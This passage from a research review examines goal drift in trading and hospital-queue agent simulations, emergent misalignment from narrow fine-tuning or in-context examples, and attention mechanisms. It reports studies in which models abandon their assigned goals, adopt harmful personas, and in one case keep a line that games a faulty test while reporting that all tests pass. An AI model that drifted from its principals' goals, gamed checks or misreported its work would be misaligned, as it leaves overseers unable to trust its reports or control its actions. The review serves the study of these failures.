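The random replies in the second test were not aimed at profits or any other goal. An agent that copied them would fail to use its tools, invest nothing and get the maximum score. The test therefore shows that agents imitate their earlier replies, but not that they adopt a goal from them.

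Arike and colleagues also checked whether drift in each test rose with phase length as it did in the original experiment. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.89 for random replies and from −0.48 to 0.77 for the repeated token. Each was calculated from only five phase lengths, and most were not statistically significant. They call this evidence "only suggestive".

Removing the record of past actions from the context gives clearer evidence that the record affects drift. The agent kept the same instruction and the same unsuitable stocks, but a longer instrumental phase no longer led to more drift. This test had no outside pressure, so it can't show how pressure and the record interact.

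In a final test, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each took over after the other had completed the instrumental phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Sonnet's phase than after its own. Sonnet drifted through action for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini. Most of these differences were not statistically significant either, but they raised the possibility that a reliable model could inherit drift from a less reliable one.

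### Taking over a run that has drifted

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this with newer models in the same simulation. They used a score that can return to zero if an agent corrects itself:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T

S is the money in stocks that suit the stated goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total. When the agent has invested everything, the score equals the share of money in unsuitable stocks. With 70% in suitable stocks and 30% in unsuitable ones, the score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.3.

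When told to maximize profits, the newer models showed little or no drift through 30 quarters of environmental pressure, while GPT-4o mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then took one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and had each model continue it for ten quarters under the same system prompt and pressure.

The experimenters repeated the takeover with goal switching, in which the agent first minimized emissions for 16 or 32 quarters and then had to maximize profits. GPT-4o mini played the emissions phase and the next ten quarters before another model took over. In a goal reversal test, each model continued its own run. After it had maximized profits for 15 quarters, the experimenters edited the system prompt to ask for minimal emissions, without announcing the change.

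| Model | Takeover after pressure | Goal switching by itself (32 quarters) | Takeover after goal switching (32 quarters) | Goal reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovered | Low drift | Recovered | Switched |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovered | Low drift | Some drift | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Some drift | Low drift | Some drift | Switched |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Adopted the drift | Low drift | Some drift | Switched |
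| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Some drift | Some drift | Some drift | Usually switched |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | Some drift | Some drift | Failed to switch |
| Qwen3 235B | Adopted the drift | Some drift | Some drift | Failed to switch |

After taking over under pressure, Qwen3 and the version of Gemini without reasoning generally moved further from the stated goal. Most models varied considerably between runs that inherited the same history, so small changes in later messages could affect whether they recovered.

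Reasoning helped in some tests. In the goal reversal test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept buying shares in oil companies because they had the highest growth forecasts. With reasoning, it noticed in one run that "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate" and decided to sell all of those shares. But reasoning didn't prevent Claude from drifting when the prompt itself set two goals, one after the other.

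Newer models may also drift without inheriting a bad run. Safder et al. (2026) report that instructions such as "preserve capital" gradually lose their influence on financial agents as market information accumulates. Their study also uses a simulated market, so the near-zero scores under pressure may not hold even for other financial tasks.

### Obedience to the system prompt and a hospital queue

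A model that always put its system prompt first should resist a misleading history. To measure how often models do this, Menon and colleagues gave agents a profit goal in the system prompt and a contrary emissions goal in the next user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run and were also among the models that drifted least. Qwen3 followed it next most often but easily inherited drift. Both versions of Gemini usually followed the user, but they readily adopted an edited system prompt in the goal reversal test.

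The weak link makes sense because the two tests pose different problems. An agent may consider a goal stated in a user's message more recent or more helpful to follow. A purchase history contains no stated goal, so it can influence a decision without the agent concluding that it outranks the system prompt.

Menon and colleagues also ran a version set in a hospital emergency room. The agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while receiving reports of deaths and complaints meant to push it toward ordering by medical need. The score was the number of insured-uninsured pairs in the wrong order, divided by the largest number possible. With two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs can be wrong, so a queue with one uninsured patient ahead of both insured ones has two wrong pairs and scores 0.5.

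Most models kept to the goal under pressure, and after taking over from GPT-4o mini they recovered much better than in the trading simulation. Only Qwen3 drifted notably after the pressure takeover. Only Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning failed to recover fully after the goal-switching takeover.

The stated goal here conflicts with what many people would consider right, so inherited drift should have been strong if trained values were its main cause. However, sorting a short queue may be easier than managing a portfolio, and the hospital experiments used only five runs for each condition.

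### Naming the goal without acting on it

Arike and colleagues asked agents at the end of each run what goal they were following. The answers generally matched the drift scores, but some were odd. After 64 quarters of profit-seeking followed by pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases, including the duty to focus exclusively on emissions in the second, but then wrote that it was in a "pure performance maximization mode". Stating the goal could also help. When answering the question in one run, GPT-4o identified two high-emission stocks in its portfolio and recommended selling them.

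The gap was clearer in the newer models. After the long goal-switching takeover, most of them correctly identified profit as the current goal and put new money into high-growth stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt told agents to use all their funds, including money they could raise by selling old investments.

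The score makes such a failure look large. Suppose an agent inherits 30 equal quarterly investments in the wrong stocks and then makes ten in the right ones. If prices don't change and it sells nothing, 30 of its 40 investments are still wrong, for a score of 0.75. Another agent could get the same score by making some wrong purchases every quarter, but only that agent would still be buying for the wrong goal.

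Unclear instructions explain only part of why models kept the old stocks. Menon and colleagues compared their prompt with an earlier one that did not explicitly mention existing investments. In the takeover after pressure, GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only with the clearer prompt, which made little or no difference for the other models. Even with the clearer prompt, most models kept old stocks after goal switching.

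Deference to earlier decisions may explain more. In one goal-switching run, Qwen3 called two of its holdings "prime candidates for sale", then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". It apparently treated the purchases as decisions that someone else had to reverse. Similarly, an office assistant might put every new urgent message first but never return to the ones it had wrongly postponed.

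Agents can also continue a routine through inertia, even when no goals conflict. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents several groups of interchangeable scheduling tools and, without telling them, changed which group worked. When a group worked for the first time, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to call it in 36% of turns and GPT-5.5 in 18%. Adding an instruction to reuse whatever had last succeeded, and to switch after a failure, reduced both figures to zero, but with the same instruction MiMo-V2.5's figure rose from 34% to 44%.

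In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent read a list of research directions but kept proposing ideas close to its latest success. It never tried several of the directions on its own initiative. But the experimenters' workflow also favoured small improvements on the latest success, so this pattern may not have come from the model.

Trained values may also contribute to drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) lists them as a likely factor, along with outside pressure and accumulated context. They could help explain why agents told to maximize profits drifted towards environmental stocks. But in the goal reversal test, Qwen3 and Claude without reasoning kept pursuing profits after the prompt had changed to an environmental goal. A preference for the environment would have made that switch easier.

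An inherited transcript can hurt a model's performance even when goals don't conflict. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, had strong models take over software repairs from weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.7% of the problems by itself, but only 67.5% when it inherited the full transcript and edited files of the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. When it inherited the files without the transcript, it solved 79.7%. The transcript therefore accounted for most of the loss.

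A transcript can also be useful. When Luna took over from Sol, removing the transcript lowered Luna's success rate from 81.0% to 75.4%. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* also found that limiting an agent's context made its performance decline faster. Deleting the transcript therefore does not always reduce drift, although it may help an agent that takes over from a less reliable one.

### What the history does to the goal

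Qwen3 and Gemini without reasoning followed the goal in their own runs but abandoned it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A strict follower of the rule "maximize profits" would make the same choice in a given quarter whatever an earlier agent had done. Drift also grew with longer histories, as a similarity account predicts if repetition strengthens the influence of past decisions.

Neither result shows that these models decided by similarity. They could have inferred a new rule from the history, namely that the fund had adopted an environmental policy, just as a model could infer one from contrary turns in a conversation. Every new quarter closely resembled the earlier ones, so both explanations predict the same purchases.

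The models that bought the right stocks but kept the old ones seem to have applied the stated rule to each new purchase without reconsidering past ones. This fits neither simple account, because copying the most similar quarters would have put their new money into low-emission stocks too, and applying the rule to all their funds would have made them sell the old stocks.

Researchers could give the next model a history that contains only stocks, then offer it bonds from oil and solar companies. This could help show whether the model is following a policy it inferred from the history or favoring options that resemble past purchases. An inferred policy should apply fully to the bonds, while the influence of resemblance should weaken.

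### Models from the second half of 2026

Nobody appears to have published results from the trading simulation for models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026), in which models took over from a weaker model that had cheated on a test or written a false record. The new model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. These tasks measure whether a model corrects another model's misconduct, and they are much shorter than the trading runs.

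Five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 97% of the tasks when they started the work themselves but only 81% when they took over work already under way. The pass rate after a takeover was 98% for Gemini 4 Argon, 84% for GPT-6 Astra and 64% for Claude Opus 5.5. Most failures came in programming tasks, where the five models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code.

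Here, too, models often recognized the problem but did not fix it. In one task, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the program would pass a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all the tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line. In a similar task, the earlier model had changed the test itself. Opus restored the original test, while Astra left the changed version.

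Wu and colleagues then showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. The new model left altered tests in place in 1 of 18 runs, compared with 17 without this information. It left lines that produced a special answer for one test in 16 of 24 runs, compared with 22. Not noticing the change could explain nearly all the failures with altered tests, but few of those with the special lines.

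## Narrow examples that change behaviour broadly

In the trading simulation, every new decision closely resembled earlier ones, so inferring a policy and copying similar cases led to the same purchases. The two are easier to tell apart when the examples and the test concern unrelated subjects. If a prompt contains eight pieces of reckless financial advice and then a question about loneliness after moving abroad, a model that relies on similarity alone is unlikely to answer recklessly.

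Adding a default habit to the context model shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the habit of answering responsibly has a weight of 1, and each of the eight reckless examples has a weight equal to its similarity to the new question. If that similarity is 0.5 for another financial question, their weights add up to 4, and the probability of a reckless answer is 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%. If the similarity is 0.01 for the question about loneliness, the probability is 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7%.

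### Insecure code and praise for dictators

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that results from training a model on examples of one kind of bad behaviour. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), discovered it by accident after fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. When they asked the model whether it was aligned with human values, it answered "No". Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make a model praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers unrelated to code. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

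Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same vulnerable code, but with the code requested for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. This suggests that the model trained without that explanation had learned something about the sort of assistant that puts flaws into code without being asked. If it had learned only to write vulnerable code, the reason for the request should have made little difference.

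Later work weakens the evidence from this control. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course version still gave misaligned answers when a prompt said the task was for educational purposes. Nadaf fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on each version. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after the ordinary version and 4.5 to 8.0% after the security-course version. The ordinary version had been expected to produce more misaligned answers, but it did not, and it may have produced fewer.

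Emergent misalignment only loosely fits the definition of goal misgeneralization, because a model that gives a harmful answer one time in five is not pursuing a goal very consistently.

### Bad examples in a prompt

Betley and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with in-context learning, but Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues reproduced it in four model families (Gemini, Kimi K2, Grok and Qwen) in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026). Given 16 narrow examples, the models gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions in 1 to 24% of cases, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. The effect could appear with as few as two examples.

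Larger models were typically more susceptible. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that larger language models make more use of rules in context, since a model has to abstract something from financial advice before applying it to friendship. Explicit reasoning did not reliably protect the models, although it had helped greatly in Camassa and Shiller's experiment, perhaps because their prompts contained an instruction that a model could recall while reasoning.

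Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety training and its tendency to follow the context. Misalignment fell when they told models to prioritise safety and rose when they told them to prioritise the context. These results fit the explanation, but they don't show what a model takes from the context it follows.

### Behaviour to continue or evidence to read

A demonstration both exposes the model to harmful text and shows it how the assistant behaves. To separate these influences, *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the harmful answers the same and changed only how they appeared in the prompt.

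Each prompt contained eight answers that gave risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. In one version, the answers appeared as an assistant's replies to users, and the prompt ended with a space for the next reply. In the other, they appeared without the users' questions, as excerpts from documents to consult. The researchers drew ten sets of answers for each subject and tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64 questions with each set.

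The model gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after seeing financial advice as demonstrations and 0.6% of the time after seeing it as documents. The figures for sports were 32.3% and 0.8%. Demonstrations led to more misaligned answers than documents in all 20 sets, and human raters who did not know which version they were judging also found this difference. When asked about isolation after moving abroad, the model that had seen the demonstrations recommended cutting off social support to force adaptation. After seeing the documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community.

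A further test used one set of financial answers in several formats.

| How the harmful answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents to consult | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
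| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect when a label marked the answers as bad or as someone else's. Even the documents had a strong effect when accompanied by an explicit instruction to continue in the same style. The same instruction produced no misaligned answers when the documents contained safe advice, so harmful content was also necessary. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary instruction following would also produce this pattern.

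Similarity of content can't explain the gap, because the harmful answers were the same in both versions. A similarity learner could still produce the gap if it took into account who was speaking, since an assistant's earlier reply resembles the reply the model is about to write. Grok 4.1 seemed to give the speaker's role a lot of weight. When told to continue the earlier pattern, it gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the financial advice appeared in its own earlier turns, but only 1.0% of the time if a tool had returned it. For Gemini, the source of the advice made little difference.

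The gap was absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5, so it depends heavily on the model. This may also be why Betley and colleagues found no effect from examples given in context. Even for Gemini, a system message that marked the harmful text as untrusted evidence reduced misalignment from 40–56% to zero in four tests, although the attacks explicitly told the model to continue the pattern.

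### Harmless facts about Hitler

Harmless examples can also change a model's behaviour broadly. Berczi and colleagues used individually harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birth in Austria near the German border or his favourite music. None of them gave his name or his political views. As Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler, its average alignment score on five unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell less, from about 91 to 74, partly because a Hitler persona would make little difference to the answers to many of the added questions.

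GPT-4.1 usually took on the identity too, but its alignment score fell only to between 70 and 80. Facts about US presidents produced answers related to those presidents in 40 to 60% of cases, but examples about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names produced essentially no change of persona, even with 90 examples in the prompt.

All three of those datasets come from earlier fine-tuning experiments. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Berczi and colleagues suggest that examples in a prompt work only if they point to a coherent character who appears often in the pretraining text. But nineteenth-century writers also appear often in that text, so the bird names may instead fail in a prompt because they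 are weak evidence about who is speaking. A modern assistant could have other reasons to use an old name.

### A trait or a familiar character

Two main explanations could account for how a model gets from narrow examples to broad behaviour. The model might infer an abstract trait, such as recklessness or a wish to harm the user, and apply it to every subject. Or it might match the examples to a familiar character from pretraining and answer as that character would. The second would be similarity at a higher level, because the model would compare the speaker in the prompt with speakers it has encountered before, even if the questions had nothing in common.

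The result from training on facts about Hitler supports the explanation that the model adopts a familiar character. The examples contain no harmful trait for the model to generalise, so the harmful views must come from what it already knows about him. Marks and colleagues reason similarly about insecure code. They argue that each training example makes the model more like the sort of character who would give that answer, and that someone who secretly inserts vulnerabilities is more likely to be malicious in other ways. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the origins of internal features that control emergent misalignment. The closest matches included recurring stories about villains and domination.

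Some evidence does not fit the idea that narrow fine-tuning gives models a single villain persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on six kinds of bad behaviour. They then asked each model to choose whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. Models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Models trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one, yet on 65 to 97% of questions they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

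When asked which of two answers they were more likely to give, the models trained on code, law and security also tended to reject their own harmful answers. This is some evidence against the explanation that they are playing a character who denies being harmful. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can change the traits that control how a model behaves without changing those that control how it describes itself. This fits the idea that a model has a collection of separate traits better than the idea that it takes on a complete character.

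The variety of the examples also matters. Nadaf found that spreading a fixed amount of bad training data over four subjects increased broad misalignment. A learner that infers a trait should respond this way, because bad advice on four subjects is evidence that the subject doesn't matter. The added examples in the partial exposure test provide the same kind of evidence. But Nadaf's finding comes from one model and rests mainly on the probabilities that model assigned to prepared answers.

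Some examples are also much more influential than others. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each piece of bad career advice contributed to a model's broad misalignment, then trained new models on different tenths of the data. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower. The influence estimates predicted these differences better than a general measure of harmfulness did. If models infer something about the speaker, the examples that reveal most about the speaker should have the most influence, whether or not they are the most harmful. But the study does not establish why some examples were more influential.

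In-context examples and fine-tuning may also differ in the kind of effect they have. Berczi and colleagues report early signs that a model in their experiment sometimes detects that it is imitating someone. In Sturgeon, Africa and Black's *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), biographical facts in a prompt changed what a model said but had little effect on an internal measure of which statements it treated as true. Fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment changed both what the model said and this internal measure.

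Examples of an invented character could help distinguish the two explanations. They could show an assistant that is reckless about money but extremely careful about health, a combination that is probably rare in fiction. A model that inferred separate traits could keep both in new situations involving money or health, while one that matched familiar characters would tend towards being reckless about both or careful about both.

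### Distance from the examples

If a model fully adopted a harmful trait or character, its answers should be about equally harmful on every question that allows a harmful answer. If it relied on similarity to the examples, its answers should be less harmful the less a question resembled the examples.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this with 12 combinations of open models and fine-tuning data. They asked each fine-tuned model 822 questions to which a harmful answer was possible. To measure the distance of a question from the training data, they compared the original model's internal activity for the question with its average activity for the training prompts:

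distance = 1 − cos(θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two patterns of activity, treated as directions in a space with many dimensions. The distance is 0 when the directions are the same and grows as they diverge.

Harm decreased with distance in all 12 cases. The average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that every increase in distance came with a decrease in harm. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07. The −0.73 correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the layer of each model that gave the best result, so distance would predict the answer to a single question less well.

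Resemblance to the training data can also affect whether misalignment appears. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told the model to format its answers as a Python string, the rate on the same questions rose to 22.3%. The format resembled the training data, but the misaligned answers were worse than anything in it. The misbehaviour was still broad, but similarity apparently determined when it appeared, much as the gate in ATRIUM determines where a learner uses a rule.

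If bad advice becomes less common as questions get further from medicine, the model has not switched completely to one trait that it applies everywhere. But the decrease does not show that the model compares each question with stored examples. Tenenbaum's learner could produce the same decrease by averaging over rules such as "give bad medical advice", "give bad advice about anything physical" and "give bad advice", because fewer of these rules cover questions further from medicine.

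The effects of format are harder to explain with rules about harm. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, broad misalignment fell by 52.5% on average across the datasets they reformatted. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good training examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost immediately, largely because their answers differed in length from those in the bad examples.

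A question's distance from the examples seems to matter less when the examples are in a prompt. Liu and colleagues separately examined 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, health, illegality or vulnerable people. After financial examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers to 28.6% of these, which implies a rate of about 33% on the other 29 questions. After sports examples, the rates were 31.4% and about 33%. These gaps are much smaller than the fall from 80% to 7% in the similarity calculation above.

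Li and colleagues also found no decrease with distance when they put eight harmful demonstrations in a prompt. However, the demonstrations were answers to broad questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and the researchers apparently still measured distance from the insecure code used in fine-tuning. Their result is therefore weak evidence about narrow examples.

If the contrast holds, it reverses the pattern in Chan and colleagues' small transformers, which relied on similarity when learning in context but not when learning through training. A large pretrained model already knows many traits and characters, so a few examples in a prompt may be enough to select one. No study appears to have given the same model the same narrow examples both in context and through training, and measured how its behaviour changes with distance from them.

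### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of pieces of bad medical advice. The examples fit a general rule G, "give bad advice", and a narrow rule N, "give bad advice about medicine". In Tenenbaum's number game, the size principle would strongly favour the narrow rule, because only medical examples have appeared. But fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the answers and not the questions. Both rules predict bad answers to medical questions, so

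p(answers | questions, G) = p(answers | questions, N)

and the examples leave the relative probability of the two rules where it was:

p(G | data) / p(N | data) = p(G) / p(N)

More medical examples would not change this ratio. The outcome depends on which rule is easier for the model to learn, and the general rule is simpler because it applies to every subject.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models learn the general solution more easily than the narrow one. The general solution fitted the training data better, was less sensitive to disturbances, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. Experts surveyed before emergent misalignment was widely known failed to predict it.

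A model can also learn the narrow solution. Soligo and colleagues achieved this by adding a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P and Q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token x, it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is zero when the models' predictions match exactly and grows as they differ more. Penalising it during fine-tuning discourages changes to the original model's behaviour that the task doesn't require.

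Changing only the size of the training steps seems less effective. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* tested 29 schedules for doing this on one model and one subject. No schedule reduced broad misalignment without worsening the fit to the training data, though other models might behave differently. The result agrees with Soligo and colleagues' finding that the general solution is the easier one.

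Good examples from outside the harmful subject should favour the narrower rule, since the general rule wrongly predicts bad answers there. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes containing poison and the rest for ordinary dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions. But when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The good recipes had taught the model to limit its bad behaviour to fish and the sea, but not to recipes.

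## What happens inside the model

A model that gives bad advice only about fish could be applying a narrow rule or comparing each question with the recipes it trained on. Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by what a system represents and uses, so researchers may not be able to tell which the model is doing from its answers alone. With an open model, they can also record the internal activity, change part of it while the model runs, and see whether the answer changes.

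A transformer holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and every layer adds to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention heads, small units that bring in information from earlier tokens. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads.

### Attention as a comparison with earlier cases

An attention head computes a key vector and a value vector from each earlier token, and a query vector from the current token. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, compare the keys to a book's index and the values to its text. The index helps a reader find the right page but does not contain the page's content.

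The head matches the query against every key and returns a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ · vᵢ

aᵢ = exp( q·kᵢ / √D ) / Σⱼ exp( q·kⱼ / √D )

Here q is the query, kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the earlier token i, and D is the number of entries in each key. The product q·kᵢ is large when the query and the key point in similar directions. The weights aᵢ are all positive and add up to 1.

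The generalized context model also divides each similarity by the sum of all of them. Suppose each of the three sorted messages in the office were a single token, with a value of 1 if the message went first and 0 if it waited. If the scores q·k / √D are −1.5 for the two messages that differ from the new one in one feature and −3 for the one that differs in both, the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Only the urgent message has a value of 1, so the output is 0.45, as in the exemplar model.

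Psychologists calculate similarity from distance, while attention uses the product q·k, but the two are closely related. *DiScoFormer* (2025) includes a proof that amounts to

aᵢ ∝ exp( |kᵢ|² / 2√D ) · exp( −|q − kᵢ|² / 2√D )

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", |kᵢ| is the length of the key, and |q − kᵢ| is the straight-line distance between the query and the key. The second factor is the context model's similarity formula with r = 2 and p = 2. The first factor gives longer keys more weight whatever the query is. If all the keys have the same length, the first factor cancels out and the weights depend only on distance.

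Others had noticed parts of this connection earlier. Jäkel, Schölkopf and Wichmann (2008) showed that the generalized context model is closely related to a statistical method that predicts from similarities, and *Transformer Dissection* (2019) described attention as a method from the same family.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, checked whether a real language model behaves like this. They gave GPT-J labelled film reviews, recorded how much attention a single head gave each example, and averaged the labels, weighting each by the attention its example received. For the best heads, this average matched the whole model's answer for up to 89.2% of new reviews.

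GPT-J was right about 89.6% of the reviews, and the best weighted averages were right about 86.4%. They agreed more often than the roughly 79% expected if their errors were unrelated, so the averages seem to reproduce some of GPT-J's mistakes too. But the researchers picked the best of several hundred heads and did not test whether changing the attention changed GPT-J's answers. As they acknowledge, a weighted average also ignores the order of the examples, which can strongly affect a real model's answers.

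### Why the formula does not exclude rules

A head compares keys and queries rather than the raw text, and training determines what information they contain. If they encode only urgency, the urgent message in the office scores 0 and the two routine ones score −3 each. The output is then 0.91, close to what the rule "urgent messages first" would give.

Earlier layers can also compute the feature that a later head compares. A calm note about water under the server-room door shares few words with other urgent messages, but if earlier layers have represented them all as urgent, their keys may be almost identical. The head would still average the examples, weighted by similarity, but the model as a whole would be acting on an abstract property. Gray's small transformer worked roughly this way, computing the rule before the comparison.

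Even what a network has learned in its weights can be equivalent to a comparison with examples. Gershman and colleagues review a proof about linear layers, which multiply their input by a table of weights. Training usually adjusts these weights a little after each error. The proof shows that the trained layer gives the same output as a memory that stores every training input with its correction, then adds up the corrections, scaling each by its input's similarity to the new input. Chan and colleagues' transformers nonetheless followed a strict rule when they learned in their weights, so a system can be equivalent to a memory of examples and still apply a rule.

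Han and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the training text, the predictions of a Bayesian learner like the one in Tenenbaum's number game approach a similarity-weighted average as the number of examples grows. The same answers can therefore be explained by hypotheses or by similarity to earlier cases. To learn more about how a model produces them, researchers have to find out what particular attention heads compare and what they pass on.

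### Induction heads

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in three steps. Suppose a model reads the name "Dursley" as two tokens, "Durs" and "ley".

1. When the name first appears, a head in an early layer records at "ley" that the previous token was "Durs".
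2. When "Durs" appears again, the query of the induction head matches this record, so the head gives most of its attention to the earlier "ley".
3. The head then raises the probability that the next token is "ley".

Induction heads use a very narrow form of similarity, an exact match of one feature. But they work for any token, including random ones the model has never seen together, so their behavior could equally be described as the rule "repeat whatever came next last time". Researchers usually identify these heads by showing a model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much attention each head gives to the token it should copy.

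Some uses of examples require more than copying. A prompt that pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ends with Egypt, doesn't contain the answer "Cairo". The model has to identify the task as naming the capital and use knowledge from its training.

### Extracting a task as a vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's activity that identifies the task. They gave GPT-J prompts with examples of a task, such as finding the opposite of a word, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed the task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured the change:

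effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

A few attention heads had large effects across many tasks. Todd and colleagues took the ten with the largest average effect and added up their recorded outputs for one task. The sum, called a function vector, represents the task and can make the model perform it when added to the model's activations on another prompt.

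The researchers added each vector about a third of the way through the network and measured accuracy on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer after ten proper examples.

| Prompt | GPT-J | GPT-J with vector | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, answers shuffled | 39.1% | 90.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| No examples | 5.5% | 57.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

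The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", GPT-J continued with the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

A prompt without examples gives the model nothing to compare the new case with, so the vector must carry information about the task itself. This is good evidence that examples can produce a representation more abstract than a collection of cases. But GPT-J had already learned many opposites in training, so the vector may select an existing skill, which is easier than representing a new rule such as one of those in *MIRAGE*.

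Function vectors are also less abstract than they first appeared. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models on the same relations in different formats. A prompt might ask for opposites in English or French, or offer multiple-choice answers. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts, which means that they had almost nothing in common.

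Opiełka and colleagues then searched for heads whose activity was similar whenever the relation was the same, even if the format differed. They called the summed output of these heads a concept vector. In all four models, the five best concept-vector heads did not overlap with the five best function-vector heads.

To compare the two kinds of vector, they used prompts that showed pairs of opposites, then English words translated into French. Given "salty", the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 tended to continue with French and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows the effect of adding vectors for the task of finding opposites.

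| Source of the vector | Effect of function vector | Effect of concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French examples | Mostly the beginnings of French words | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple-choice examples | An opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The concept vectors generally had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but they transferred better to a new format. The model therefore contained a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but the heads that contributed most to its answers also encoded the format of the examples. This could help explain why models in *MIRAGE* did worse when the examples and the new case were in different formats.

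### Which heads use the examples

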